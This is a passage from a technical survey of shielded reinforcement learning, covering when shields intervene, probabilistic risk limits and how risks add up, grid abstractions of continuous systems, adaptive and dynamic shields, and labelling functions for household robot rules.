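On the larger grid, the robot also had to visit coloured regions in order. The shield's model was exact on both grids. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn at most 7.5 degrees. Its learner received the car's position and heading, while the shield received only which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away. In Seaquest, the learner received only the screen, while the shield received oxygen, depth and the number of divers directly from the simulator, which a real submarine would have to measure.

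Shielding sped up learning elsewhere but left the Seaquest score unchanged. The two Seaquest rules affect only when the submarine surfaces, and most of the game consists of picking up divers and avoiding or shooting things. On the 15-by-9 grid, agents that submitted a single action or received penalties for corrected actions settled on a longer path. The cause is probably how the agents explored, since a penalty shouldn't change which behaviour is best when an agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself. Whatever the cause, the success of penalties on the quadrotor may not generalize to other tasks.

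The experiments showed that shielded learning can work in toy environments with simple rules, but they did not settle whether a shield should act before or after the learner chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues built both kinds of shield for the car, but the comparison they reported was between shielded and unshielded learning.

### A drone that tries to collide

Könighofer and colleagues describe a more recent experiment with two drones in their November 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*. The shield's model treats the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The agent receives a reward when its drone reaches the target, a small penalty for every step and a penalty for a collision.

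The researchers used a pre-emptive shield and the masked version of PPO with its default settings, and averaged the results over five runs. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The hard part of this task is avoiding the other drone, which the shield did for the agent. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward.

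Pranger and Könighofer obtained a starker result in 2026 with a similar task, in which an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield allowed for any route. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low throughout training. Both demonstrations used small grids, a pre-emptive shield and an accurate model, so they are evidence for shielding but provide little evidence about whether a shield should act before or after the learner chooses.

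### Choosing a position

Krasowski and colleagues compared shielding before and after the learner chooses. In their quadrotor experiment, masking, random replacement and projection all prevented every violation, while the unshielded agents still committed some even after training converged. Replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least.

Post-posed shields did better in this comparison, but the masks were at a disadvantage. Two of the quadrotor's controls vary continuously, and the masking method could describe the safe settings only as a box centred on the midpoint of their full range. If the safe settings lie mostly to one side, such a box leaves many of them out. The paper reports that masking was easy to build and effective when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. It advises against projection unless an engineer already has a suitable formula for the safe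 set, because small numerical errors can leave the calculation without a solution. Projection also pushes the system to the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remain at the next step.

For a new agent with a short list of actions, a pre-emptive shield is the natural choice if the learning algorithm accepts masks, because the agent keeps the final decision and no reward has to be reassigned. A post-posed shield suits continuous controls and algorithms without a masked version. It can also need less computation when the safety check runs live, since a mask requires checking every action, whereas a replacement requires checking only the proposed action and having one fallback that is known to be safe. This difference hardly matters for a shield that only looks up a precomputed table.

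If the policy is already trained, or comes from a supplier who doesn't reveal how it works, a post-posed shield is usually the only option. It guarantees the same safety as during training, but the agent may perform the task less well. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that frequent corrections can carry a robot far from its intended behaviour. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that because a minimally interfering shield waits until the agent is about to do something unsafe, the system can oscillate at the edge of the safe region as the policy moves it outwards and the shield moves it back.

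The kitchen robot could get stuck in a similar way. Suppose its finished policy keeps choosing to turn on the stove, and the shield substitutes "wait" whenever waiting is safe. Starting with 5 units, the robot waits three times, and the shield sends it to the charger only when it has 2 units left. If the policy instead gives the shield a ranked list with "leave" as its second choice, the shield can send the robot to the charger at once. Otherwise, more training with the shield in place could teach the robot to leave earlier. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) builds on this effect by training robot policies with the same filter they will use after training, so that they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

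## What if safety can only be made likely?

A worst-case shield lets the kitchen robot cook only if the model limits how many times in a row the knob can fail, and real parts rarely come with such a limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same problem for sensors and actuators, where assuming that the parts never fail is too optimistic and assuming that they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. The usual compromise is to give each failure a probability and accept a small risk.

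### A limit on the risk of each action

A probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent, by acting as safely as it can afterwards, can keep the probability of a violation within h steps at or below ε. The engineer chooses the horizon h and the limit ε.

Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is itself a violation, and 0 for every other state when h = 0. For the remaining cases, the algorithm computes

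v(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1)

x(s, h) = min v(s, a, h),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, P gives their probabilities and the minimum runs over all actions a. The number v(s, a, h) is the risk of action a, and the shield allows a if this risk is at most ε. The safety game asked whether the environment could force a violation, whereas this recursion averages over what the environment might do. The computing time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

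Suppose each time the kitchen robot tries to turn the stove off, the knob independently has a 10% chance of failing. If the robot turns the stove on with 4 units of charge, it has enough left for only one attempt to turn it off, so the risk is 0.1. With 5 units it has two attempts, and the risk is 0.1² = 0.01. With 6 units the risk is 0.001.

| Charge before turning on | Attempts to turn off | Risk | Allowed at ε = 0.1? | At ε = 0.01? | At ε = 0.001? |
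|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 4 units | 1 | 0.1 | yes | no | no |
| 5 units | 2 | 0.01 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 units | 3 | 0.001 | yes | yes | yes |

A limit of zero still forbids cooking at any charge, because the risk never reaches zero.

Unlike a worst-case shield, a probabilistic shield can run out of allowed actions. Say ε is 0.01 and the robot turns the stove on with 5 units left. If its first attempt to turn the stove off fails, it has 3 units left and the stove is still on. Trying the knob again is the safest action, but it now carries a risk of 0.1, so no action meets the limit. Könighofer and colleagues advise engineers to prepare a fallback for such states, such as braking, landing, or allowing only the safest action.

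### How far ahead should the shield look?

An event with a small but constant probability at every step is certain to happen eventually. A drone that flies in gusty wind forever will crash, so a probabilistic shield with an infinite horizon would be almost as strict as a worst-case one. Engineers therefore use a finite horizon, such as the mission length, the expected battery life or the duration of an emergency procedure.

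A shield with too short a horizon misses risks. If the kitchen robot has 4 units and the shield looks only three steps ahead, turning on the stove appears to carry no risk. The robot could turn it on and wait twice, and after those three steps it would still have 1 unit and would have broken no rule.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with horizons from 6 to 200 steps and a risk limit of 5%. In one simulated environment, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other gives more reward, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state. With horizons up to 75 steps, the trained agent took the risky road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, no runs were unsafe. The danger presumably comes late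 on the road, because if the risk were spread evenly, it would have exceeded 5% within about a dozen steps.

In another environment the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

### Fixed and relative limits

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoided the problem of having no allowed action by comparing each action with the safest one available. Let val(a) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation after action a, and let optval be the smallest such value in the current state. Their shield allows a if

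δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = ½ an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action carries a risk of 10%, the shield allows risks up to 20%. The safest action always passes the test. An engineer can also change δ while the system runs without computing the risks again, because the shield keeps them in a table.

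The paper's introduction describes δ as a limit on how much an action may increase the risk, which suggests a difference, but the definition uses a ratio. When the safest action carries no risk, optval is zero, and any δ above zero blocks every action that carries any risk. The kitchen robot with the stove off and enough charge can always return safely to its charger, so the ratio test would never let it cook. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour on all their test problems and also tried limiting the difference instead. The ratio is too permissive when even the safest action is risky. If the lowest possible risk is 40% and δ = ½, it would allow an action with a risk of 80%.

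### Allowed risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate a deeper difficulty with a thought experiment. An agent passes through four states in a row. In each, it can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a violation with probability 0.1. The probability of a violation over the four steps should be at most 0.1, so the agent may choose B at most once. If the agent has reached the second state, should the shield allow B there?

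The shield could allow B, because the agent can choose A from then on and stay within the limit. It could instead allow B only if the agent did not choose it in the first state. It could also forbid B altogether, but in other environments that rule can leave the agent with no allowed action.

The probabilistic shield defined above gives the first answer. It evaluates only future risk at each step, so it allows B every time. An agent that chooses B four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of causing a violation, although each choice passed the shield's test. Taking a 1% risk 100 times gives a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one violation. A kitchen robot that cooks once a day, starting with 5 units each time, would have a 97% chance of breaking a rule at least once in a year. Starting with 6 units would lower this to 31%, and 8 would lower it to about 0.4%.

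Könighofer and colleagues accept this weakness. They argue that a shield that remembers past risks tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and that it restricts the agent because of dangers it has already escaped. Their view is reasonable for choosing the next action. But a household that wants to know how likely a fire is this year needs a bound on the total risk, which a limit on each decision doesn't provide.

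Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter test that assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices after the current action. This would bound the total, but it can leave the agent with no allowed action. In the kitchen, it would block every action, because the robot could always run its battery flat afterwards.

Several newer methods keep a risk budget instead. *ProSh* (2025) pairs each state with the risk that the agent may still take, and requires the average budget after a step to approximately equal the budget before it. In the thought experiment, an agent with a budget of 0.1 that chooses B has a 10% chance of a violation and a 90% chance of continuing with some new budget b. Since 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · b must equal 0.1, b is zero, and the agent can't choose B again. The guarantee in *ProSh* is about expected discounted cost, which gives later violations less weight.

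*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds a shield for a limit on total risk and proves that an agent trained with it stays within that limit. The shielded problem has more states and actions than the original, which may slow learning. *RECREG* (2026) gives each time step its own risk budget. If the budgets add up to at most ε, and a backup policy meets the limit from every starting state, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof adds up the probabilities of the separate failures, so the failures don't have to be independent. But the budgets can be small, since a total of 5% spread evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.05% for each.

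Heck and colleagues prove that when the limit on the probability of a violation lies strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general both guarantee that limit and allow every safe policy. Alshiekh and colleagues showed that a shield can do both when the limit is zero. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot enters the left or the right room. In each room, one action is harmless and the other certainly causes a violation, and the total limit is 50%. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is. To allow both such policies, a shield must allow the harmful action in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that causes a violation every time.

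If the robot proposes the harmful action in the left room, the run so far doesn't show what it would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the first policy, which met the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block the harmful action in the right room, which interferes with the second policy.

Heck and colleagues therefore build a shield that at first allows only the safest actions and gradually permits riskier ones. After each run, the algorithm goes through the choices the agent proposed and allows each one that would keep the total risk within the limit whatever policy the agent followed. The agent may then make that choice in later runs when the same history recurs. Updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee.

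The new shield was tested on small grid worlds and on a power-management problem, in which a device tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In the power-management problem, an agent that ignored safety had a 47.9% chance of causing a violation. A shield that limited the extra risk of each decision did not lower that chance, although the limit on total risk was 1%. The new shield reduced the risk to 1.0% and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, barely more than the 77% allowed by a shield that permitted only the safest actions. The gain was larger for a delivery drone with a 20% risk limit, where the new shield allowed 54% of the choices and the safest-actions shield allowed 21%.

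### Wind, ghosts and forklifts

Limits on the risk of each decision can still make learning much safer, and most of the experiments use them. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a drone that delivers a package between buildings. In every grid cell, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone downwind. They trained some agents without a shield and others with pre-emptive shields that looked 20 steps ahead and had risk limits of 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

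Agents with lower limits crashed less often during training. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With a limit of zero, the agent flew all the way around the building and ended with a lower reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, the agents still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. They learned faster and earned higher rewards than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a limit of zero. As expected, the zero limit did worst in a world where the direct route is never perfectly safe.

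Jansen and colleagues had tested their relative limit on PAC-MAN, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They first estimated from observations in small mazes how likely the ghosts were to turn each way. The shield could ignore the dots, which shrank the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². That was still too many to analyse at once, so the program computed the risks for each decision separately, over ten steps and for one ghost at a time, and then combined the results. The agents trained for 300 games:

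| Maze size | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer. In a second experiment, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse with other forklifts. The shield covered only its decisions at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Shielding two crossings raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%.

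### Analysing only what can come next

The shield for the largest PAC-MAN maze took about six hours to compute on one processor core, and most of the analysed situations would never occur in a given game. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) instead computes the shield while the agent is running. A robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing. During that time, the program works out where the other agents could be when the robot arrives, and computes the risk of each route it could take from there. If another agent commits to a route in the meantime, the program can update the result.

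They tested this on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake through corridors to reach apples first. The shield looked 15 steps ahead and used the same ratio test as Jansen and colleagues. During training, the shielded agent never lost a game through a collision. Afterwards, it won about 96% of its games, compared with about 54% for an unshielded agent.

Even in the slowest case, the computation took less than a second for horizons up to 17 steps. At 20 steps, the slowest case took about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. Online shielding therefore suits large environments where the agent has time between decisions and the danger is near. It would not detect a risk like the one on the 100-step road.

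### When the probabilities are unknown

All these shields need the model's probabilities, which an engineer often has to estimate. If the kitchen knob has failed twice in twenty attempts, the best estimate of its failure rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The risk of turning the stove on with 5 units is then between 0.0001 and 0.09. If the limit is 0.01, a robust shield blocks the action because it uses the highest risk in that range, while an optimistic shield uses the lowest and allows it.

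Brorholt and colleagues let the shield improve as the agent learns. Their method requires the engineer to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The program counts how often each transition occurs during training, uses the counts to estimate a range for its probability, and recomputes the shield, by default after every 1,000 runs. More data narrows the ranges, so a robust shield can become less strict.

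A robot that is never allowed to turn on the stove can't learn how reliable the knob is. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action in 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. Letting the agent bypass the shield helps it learn, but the shield then does not fully protect it during training, which would be hard to accept for a robot working near people.

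Each experiment was run 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. Near the gravity well, 99.2% of runs after training were unsafe without a shield, and 3.9% were unsafe with the adaptive shield. But the agent earned less than half as much reward with the adaptive shield as with the one computed from the true probabilities. In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, 8.3% of runs were unsafe despite the 5% limit. The shield often found no action within the limit there, so it allowed those close to the safest. A robust shield could also keep the agent on a mediocre route, because the agent had visited it often and less familiar routes looked riskier.

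Learning from existing records avoids exploration altogether. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a robust shield from a fixed dataset. They prove that, with a confidence chosen in advance, every action the shield allows also meets the risk limit in the true environment. The shield may block actions that meet the limit under the true probabilities, and this is more likely for actions with fewer records.

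## How is a continuous world reduced to a finite model?

A safety game needs a finite graph, but a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values. Engineers usually divide these values into a grid of cells and treat each cell as one state of the game. The result is a valid abstraction only if every behaviour of the real system is also a behaviour of the model. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, express this requirement as a condition on single steps. If T(s, a)(s′) is the probability density of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, the model needs a transition from cell C to cell C′ under a whenever

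T(s, a)(s′) > 0 for some s in C and some s′ in C′.

The states that the robot can reach in one step from anywhere in a cell C form a reachable set. The model needs a transition from C to every cell that overlaps this set, even if the robot can get there from only one point in C. If no transition is missing, a shield computed for the cells also works for the real robot, which looks up its current cell and takes one of the actions allowed there. However, the grid may be too coarse to yield a shield even when the robot could stay safe.

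### A robot that has to stop at a line

Consider a robot that drives towards the top of a staircase and must not cross a line on the floor. Its distance to the line is d metres, at first less than 24, and its speed v is at most 3 metres per second. Once a second it either holds its speed or brakes. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the speed change at once, after which the robot drives at the new speed for one second:

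hold: v′ = v, d′ = d − v

brake: v′ = max(v − 1, 0), d′ = d − v′

At 3 m/s, a braking robot covers 2 metres, then 1 metre, and then stands still, so it needs 3 metres to stop.

An engineer divides the distance into twelve cells of 2 metres and the speed into four ranges: standing still, up to 1 m/s, above 1 and up to 2 m/s, and above 2 and up to 3 m/s. This makes 48 states. In one of them, the robot is 6 to 8 metres from the line and in the fastest range. If it brakes, it covers between 1 and 2 metres and ends up 4 to 7 metres from the line. This reachable set overlaps two cells, 4 to 6 metres and 6 to 8 metres, so the model needs a transition to both. A real robot at 6.5 metres and 2.5 m/s would always end up at 5 metres, but in the game the environment may choose either cell.

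The backward passes then work as in any other safety game. A robot less than 2 metres from the line and moving at 1 to 2 m/s may cross the line even if it brakes, because it might already be right at the line, so that state is lost. A robot 2 to 4 metres away in the fastest range can end up in the lost state after braking once, so its state is lost too. From 4 metres or more, it can always stop in time. The shield lets it hold its speed in the fastest range only if it is at least 8 metres away, because from any closer it could end up less than 4 metres away.

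### Larger cells forbid more

The same calculation with other cell lengths gives the following limits for the fastest range:

| Cell length | States | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to hold speed for another second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 96 | 3 m | 6 m |
| 2 m | 48 | 4 m | 8 m |
| 4 m | 24 | 8 m | 12 m |
| 8 m | 12 | 16 m | never allowed |

At 3 m/s the true limits are 3 and 6 metres. Larger cells give limits above these, partly because a single losing point makes the whole cell losing. The model also doesn't record where in a cell the robot is. With 4-metre cells, a robot that starts 4 metres from the line at 3 m/s is 2 metres away after braking once. The model records only that the robot is between 0 and 4 metres away, so the calculation has to allow for the worst position in that range.

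Shorter distance cells would not improve on the first row, because the model treats every robot in the fastest range as if it were moving at 3 m/s. A robot at 2.2 m/s needs only 1.4 metres to stop. Narrower speed ranges would account for this but add more states. With 100 intervals per variable, a grid has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six.

A coarse grid can also fail completely. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) gives the example of a point that circles an obstacle at a constant radius and so never hits it. On the paper's grid of square cells, each cell contains some point from which the next step leads into a cell already marked unsafe, so the backward passes eventually mark the entire grid unsafe.

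### Choosing better coordinates

Their solution is to keep the grid coarse but change its coordinates. If the grid uses the point's angle and radius, its cells line up with the point's path. The radius never changes, so no safe cell leads to an unsafe one.

The braking robot has a similar quantity, its margin m = d − s(v), where s(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v. Braking leaves the margin unchanged because d and s(v) fall by the same amount, while holding speed reduces the margin by v. The shield can therefore allow the robot to hold its speed whenever m ≥ v, which reproduces the true limit of 6 metres at 3 m/s.

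Brorholt and colleagues tried such changes on three simulated systems. In one, a controller must keep a bouncing ball from ever coming to rest. Every tenth of a second it decides whether to hit the ball, which it can do only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Replacing height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free flight, cut the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The 19 minutes seem to come from the 2023 paper, whose grid had 3.6 million cells, so the comparison of times is rough. The second variable has to be velocity, because energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and every cell in a grid over those two is marked unsafe.

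For a satellite that must avoid several obstacles, switching the grid's coordinates to angle and radius cut the number of cells from 176,400 to 27,300 and the time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The original grid had also wrongly marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, and the switch corrected this.

The third system, a cart balancing a pole, has no such convenient quantity. The researchers ran only three backward passes on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting boundary, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the number of cells from 900 to 400, a much smaller gain, so the method works best when someone knows the system's physics.

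### Proving the reachable sets or sampling them

Computing the braking robot's reachable set takes two subtractions. Reachable sets are much harder to compute for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes such as a bounce. No algorithm can always decide, for hybrid systems in general, whether one cell is reachable from another. There are two ways around this, one of which can include unreachable cells while the other can miss reachable ones.

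A reachability tool computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach from a given cell. The model may then include transitions that never happen, which makes the shield stricter but keeps it safe. The alternative is to simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each cell and record where it ends up. This is faster, but the model lacks any transition that does not occur in the simulations, so the abstraction may be invalid and the safety proof no longer applies.

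In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues compared the two methods on the bouncing ball and applied sampling to three more problems. The table gives the results with four sample points per dimension:

| Problem | Cells | Method | Time | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | Reachability tool | 41 h 5 min | Proof |
| Bouncing ball | 3.6 million | Sampling | 19 min | Simulated runs |
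| Car following another car | 1.5 million | Sampling | 36 min | Simulated runs |
| Voltage converter | 7.0 million | Sampling | 1 h 19 min | Simulated runs |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | Sampling | 5 h 23 min | Simulated runs |

To test a sampled shield, the researchers let an agent choose actions at random for a million runs, since a trained agent might have learned to avoid violations and would test the shield less. None of the shields in the table allowed a violation. At 99% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about five in a million after a million runs without a violation. This is strong evidence about the simulator, but not a proof.

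Sampling too few points can produce an unsafe shield. On a coarser grid for the ball, a shield built with two points per dimension failed in testing, but one built with four did not. On the voltage converter's coarsest grid, a shield built with two points per dimension passed every test, but with three or four points the algorithm classified the starting state as unsafe. The extra samples had evidently revealed transitions missing from the first model, so the first shield existed only because its model was incomplete.

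The proof-based method can fail too. When the researchers doubled the tool's internal time step, it ran for more than 24 hours and then classified the ball's starting state as unsafe. It also produced no shield on the coarser grid where sampling with four points had succeeded.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the sampling method for models written in Uppaal, a program for analysing timed systems. The earlier version sampled random effects systematically, but the new tool has the simulator draw them, so it can miss rare outcomes unless the user asks for more repetitions.

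The user can also invalidate the model by leaving out a variable, because the tool fixes every omitted variable at its initial value. Suppose the robot brakes more slowly with a full tray. If the user omits the tray's weight and the initial state has an empty tray, every simulation will show an empty robot braking, and the shield will let a loaded robot get too close to the stairs. The user can safely omit a variable that only records a score, or one that has the same value whenever the controller acts.

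By default, the tool reports an error when a simulation leaves the grid, but the user can instead declare all states outside it safe or unsafe. For the ball, declaring them unsafe produces a stricter shield, which forbids hitting a ball that is already moving too fast.

### When reality departs from the model

If the floor by the stairs is wet, braking might reduce the robot's speed by only half a metre per second. The robot would slow from 3 to 2.5 m/s, although under the model its speed must now be between 1 and 2 m/s. As with the burst pipe in the water tank, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues would then allow every action, including holding speed all the way to the stairs, and nothing would warn the operator that the guarantee no longer held.

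A grid shield that only looks up the current cell, by contrast, places the robot in a cell closer to the line and still in the fastest speed range. If that cell is in the winning region, the shield keeps restricting actions as before. Otherwise, it allows no action, and the robot needs a fallback such as emergency braking. This is better than permitting every action, but the robot may still be unable to stop, because the shield's model is based on braking on a dry floor.

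Some errors in the physics do not matter. If the robot slows from 2.5 to 1.6 m/s instead of 1.5, its speed is still in the range the model predicted, and it still covers between 1 and 2 metres. The proof holds as long as the model allows the robot's sequence of cells. Large cells therefore tolerate small errors, which partly makes up for the actions they forbid. An engineer can get the same protection on a fine grid by adding a specified disturbance to the motion before computing the reachable sets.

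### Doing without a hand-made grid

The rule can sometimes supply the boundaries. Könighofer and colleagues point to work by Rodriguez and colleagues on rules in LTL modulo theories, an extension of LTL whose propositions can be statements about numbers. For example, G(d < 5 → v ≤ 1) limits the robot to 1 m/s within 5 metres of the stairs. This formula divides all distances and speeds into four groups, according to whether d < 5 and whether v ≤ 1. If another rule mentions d < 2, an arithmetic solver can discard the impossible case in which d < 2 is true and d < 5 is false.

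The numbers aren't rounded, so a shield proved correct for such a formula is correct for the real numbers in it. But the formula covers only what somebody wrote into it. The four groups don't show how quickly the robot can slow down from 3 m/s, so the rule about the stairs would also need a description of the brakes.

If no description exists, a program can try to learn a model from recorded runs of a black box, a system whose inner workings are unknown. In 2022, Waga and colleagues proposed a method that does this while the agent trains, building a finite automaton and deriving the shield from it. This reduced violations during training in their experiments. It can't guarantee that none will occur, because the recorded runs may never have shown the behaviour that matters. If the brakes have worked in every run so far, for example, the runs contain no evidence from which to learn that they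 can fail. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some prior model unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise there is no way to know which actions to block.

### Updating the shield when the map changes

All these shields are computed for a fixed rule, but a household robot may find a chair where there was none yesterday. Computing a new shield at that moment may take too long, and there are too many possible arrangements of furniture to prepare a shield for each. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that sees obstacles only within a square around itself. On the coarsest grid, the square has 20 × 20 = 400 position cells, any of which may be blocked, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible maps. Before the robot starts, the program computes 400 shields, each for a single blocked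 cell. When the robot sees which cells are blocked, the program combines the matching shields.

The program first keeps only the actions that all the matching shields allow. This can leave no action at all, for example when one obstacle can be avoided only by swerving left and another only by swerving right. The program therefore runs the backward passes again to remove such dead ends and every action that could lead to them. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is as permissive as a shield computed from scratch on the same grid. The passes run faster because the separate shields have already ruled out many actions.

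The robot also has to switch safely from one shield to the next. An obstacle may lie just beyond its view, so the program treats everything outside the visible square as blocked. Even so, a newly seen obstacle can leave the new shield with no safe action from the robot's position. The robot then keeps using the old shield until a new one covers its current state. The old shield remains valid as long as the obstacles stand still. The proof relies on this assumption, so it doesn't cover a child or a dog crossing the room.

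The researchers simulated a steered robot with small random disturbances, using reachable sets that are certain to contain the true ones. The preparation took minutes on a personal computer:

| Cell size (position, heading in radians) | States in the visible square (approx.) | Building the model | Computing the single-obstacle shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30 | 8,400 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
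| 0.08, 0.25 | 16,000 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.20 | 37,000 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Across 70 random navigation tasks per grid, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was up to five times faster than recomputing it, and the speedup was largest on the finest grid. The robot never collided with anything, consistent with the proof, but it sometimes got stuck.

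The simulated robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so an update that takes a second or more would come too late for the next decision. The robot could in principle keep using the old shield during the update, because that shield stays valid while the obstacles don't move. A real robot that couldn't do this would have to stop and wait, or use a coarser grid that forbids more of its moves.

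## How does a robot know whether a rule's conditions hold?

A shield for a staircase needs only a distance and a speed, but most household rules concern things like open fridges, lit burners and children. The labelling function uses the robot's state or sensor data to assign true or false to propositions such as "the fridge is open". The proofs so far assumed these values are always correct.

### Predicates and thresholds

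Engineers usually build propositions from predicates, which are templates with gaps for objects. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses seven predicates to check household plans that a language model writes. For example, agent_at(kitchen) is true when the robot is in the kitchen, and is_grabbed(knife) is true when it is holding the knife. is_on(book, shelf) means that the book is on top of the shelf, whereas is_switchedon(stove) means that the stove is lit. Each simulated home contained about 105 objects, so is_on alone could produce 105 × 104, or about 10,900, propositions. The labelling function has to evaluate only those that appear in a rule.

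Many predicates also need a threshold. "A child is near" requires a way to recognise children and a distance that counts as near, say 1.5 metres. Signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for real-valued signals, can use the measured distance to calculate a margin as well as a true-or-false value. If the child is d metres away, the margin is d − 1.5. A positive margin is the number of metres the child can approach before reaching the threshold.

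*Video2STL* (2026) fits thresholds to recordings of successful robot runs. For a quantity that should stay small, such as a positioning error, it uses a high percentile like the 95th, so that one odd run doesn't set the limit. This works for a rule such as "the cup is on the coaster", but less well for a rule about keeping a safe distance from a child, because successful runs show how close the robot usually came to people, which may be closer than is safe.

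### Where the truth values come from

The labelling function can read truth values directly from a simulator, as in Yang and colleagues' work. For their tests on Spot, a four-legged robot, they used a scanned map of a room with 23 objects and landmarks. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a semantic graph, a map of regions and objects that the robot extends as it moves. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses hand-written tests to compute spatial relations between objects, and assumes that the robot already knows which objects are present.

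A robot can also send its camera image to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and ask "Is the fridge open?" Or the fridge can report its own state.

| Source | What it can supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's internal state | Every proposition, without error | Unavailable in a real home |
| Scanned map | Rooms, furniture and landmarks | Out of date once somebody moves something |
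| Semantic graph | Objects and people the robot has found | Lacks anything the robot hasn't seen or recognised |
| Vision-language model | Almost anything a question can describe | Wrong answers that look like right ones |
| Appliance's own sensor | The appliance's setting or temperature | Broken sensor or lost connection |

An appliance's sensor works even when the robot is in another room. If the connection drops, the robot can detect that the reading is missing, whereas a vision-language model may give a confident answer about a knob that isn't visible.

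### Propositions about commands

In Ravichandran and colleagues' work, the propositions are about commands. For instance, goto(region_1) is true at the step where the plan sends the robot to region 1. A program can read this from the plan with certainty, without a camera. However, the proposition is true even if a closed door keeps the robot from getting there.

A rule over commands such as goto(region_1) also cannot notice that a pan has become hot. The rule G ¬touch(pan) forbids touching the pan at any time. To forbid it only while the pan is hot, the rule needs a proposition about the pan's state:

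G(pan_hot → ¬touch(pan))

The plan supplies the truth value of touch(pan), but pan_hot needs a sensor.

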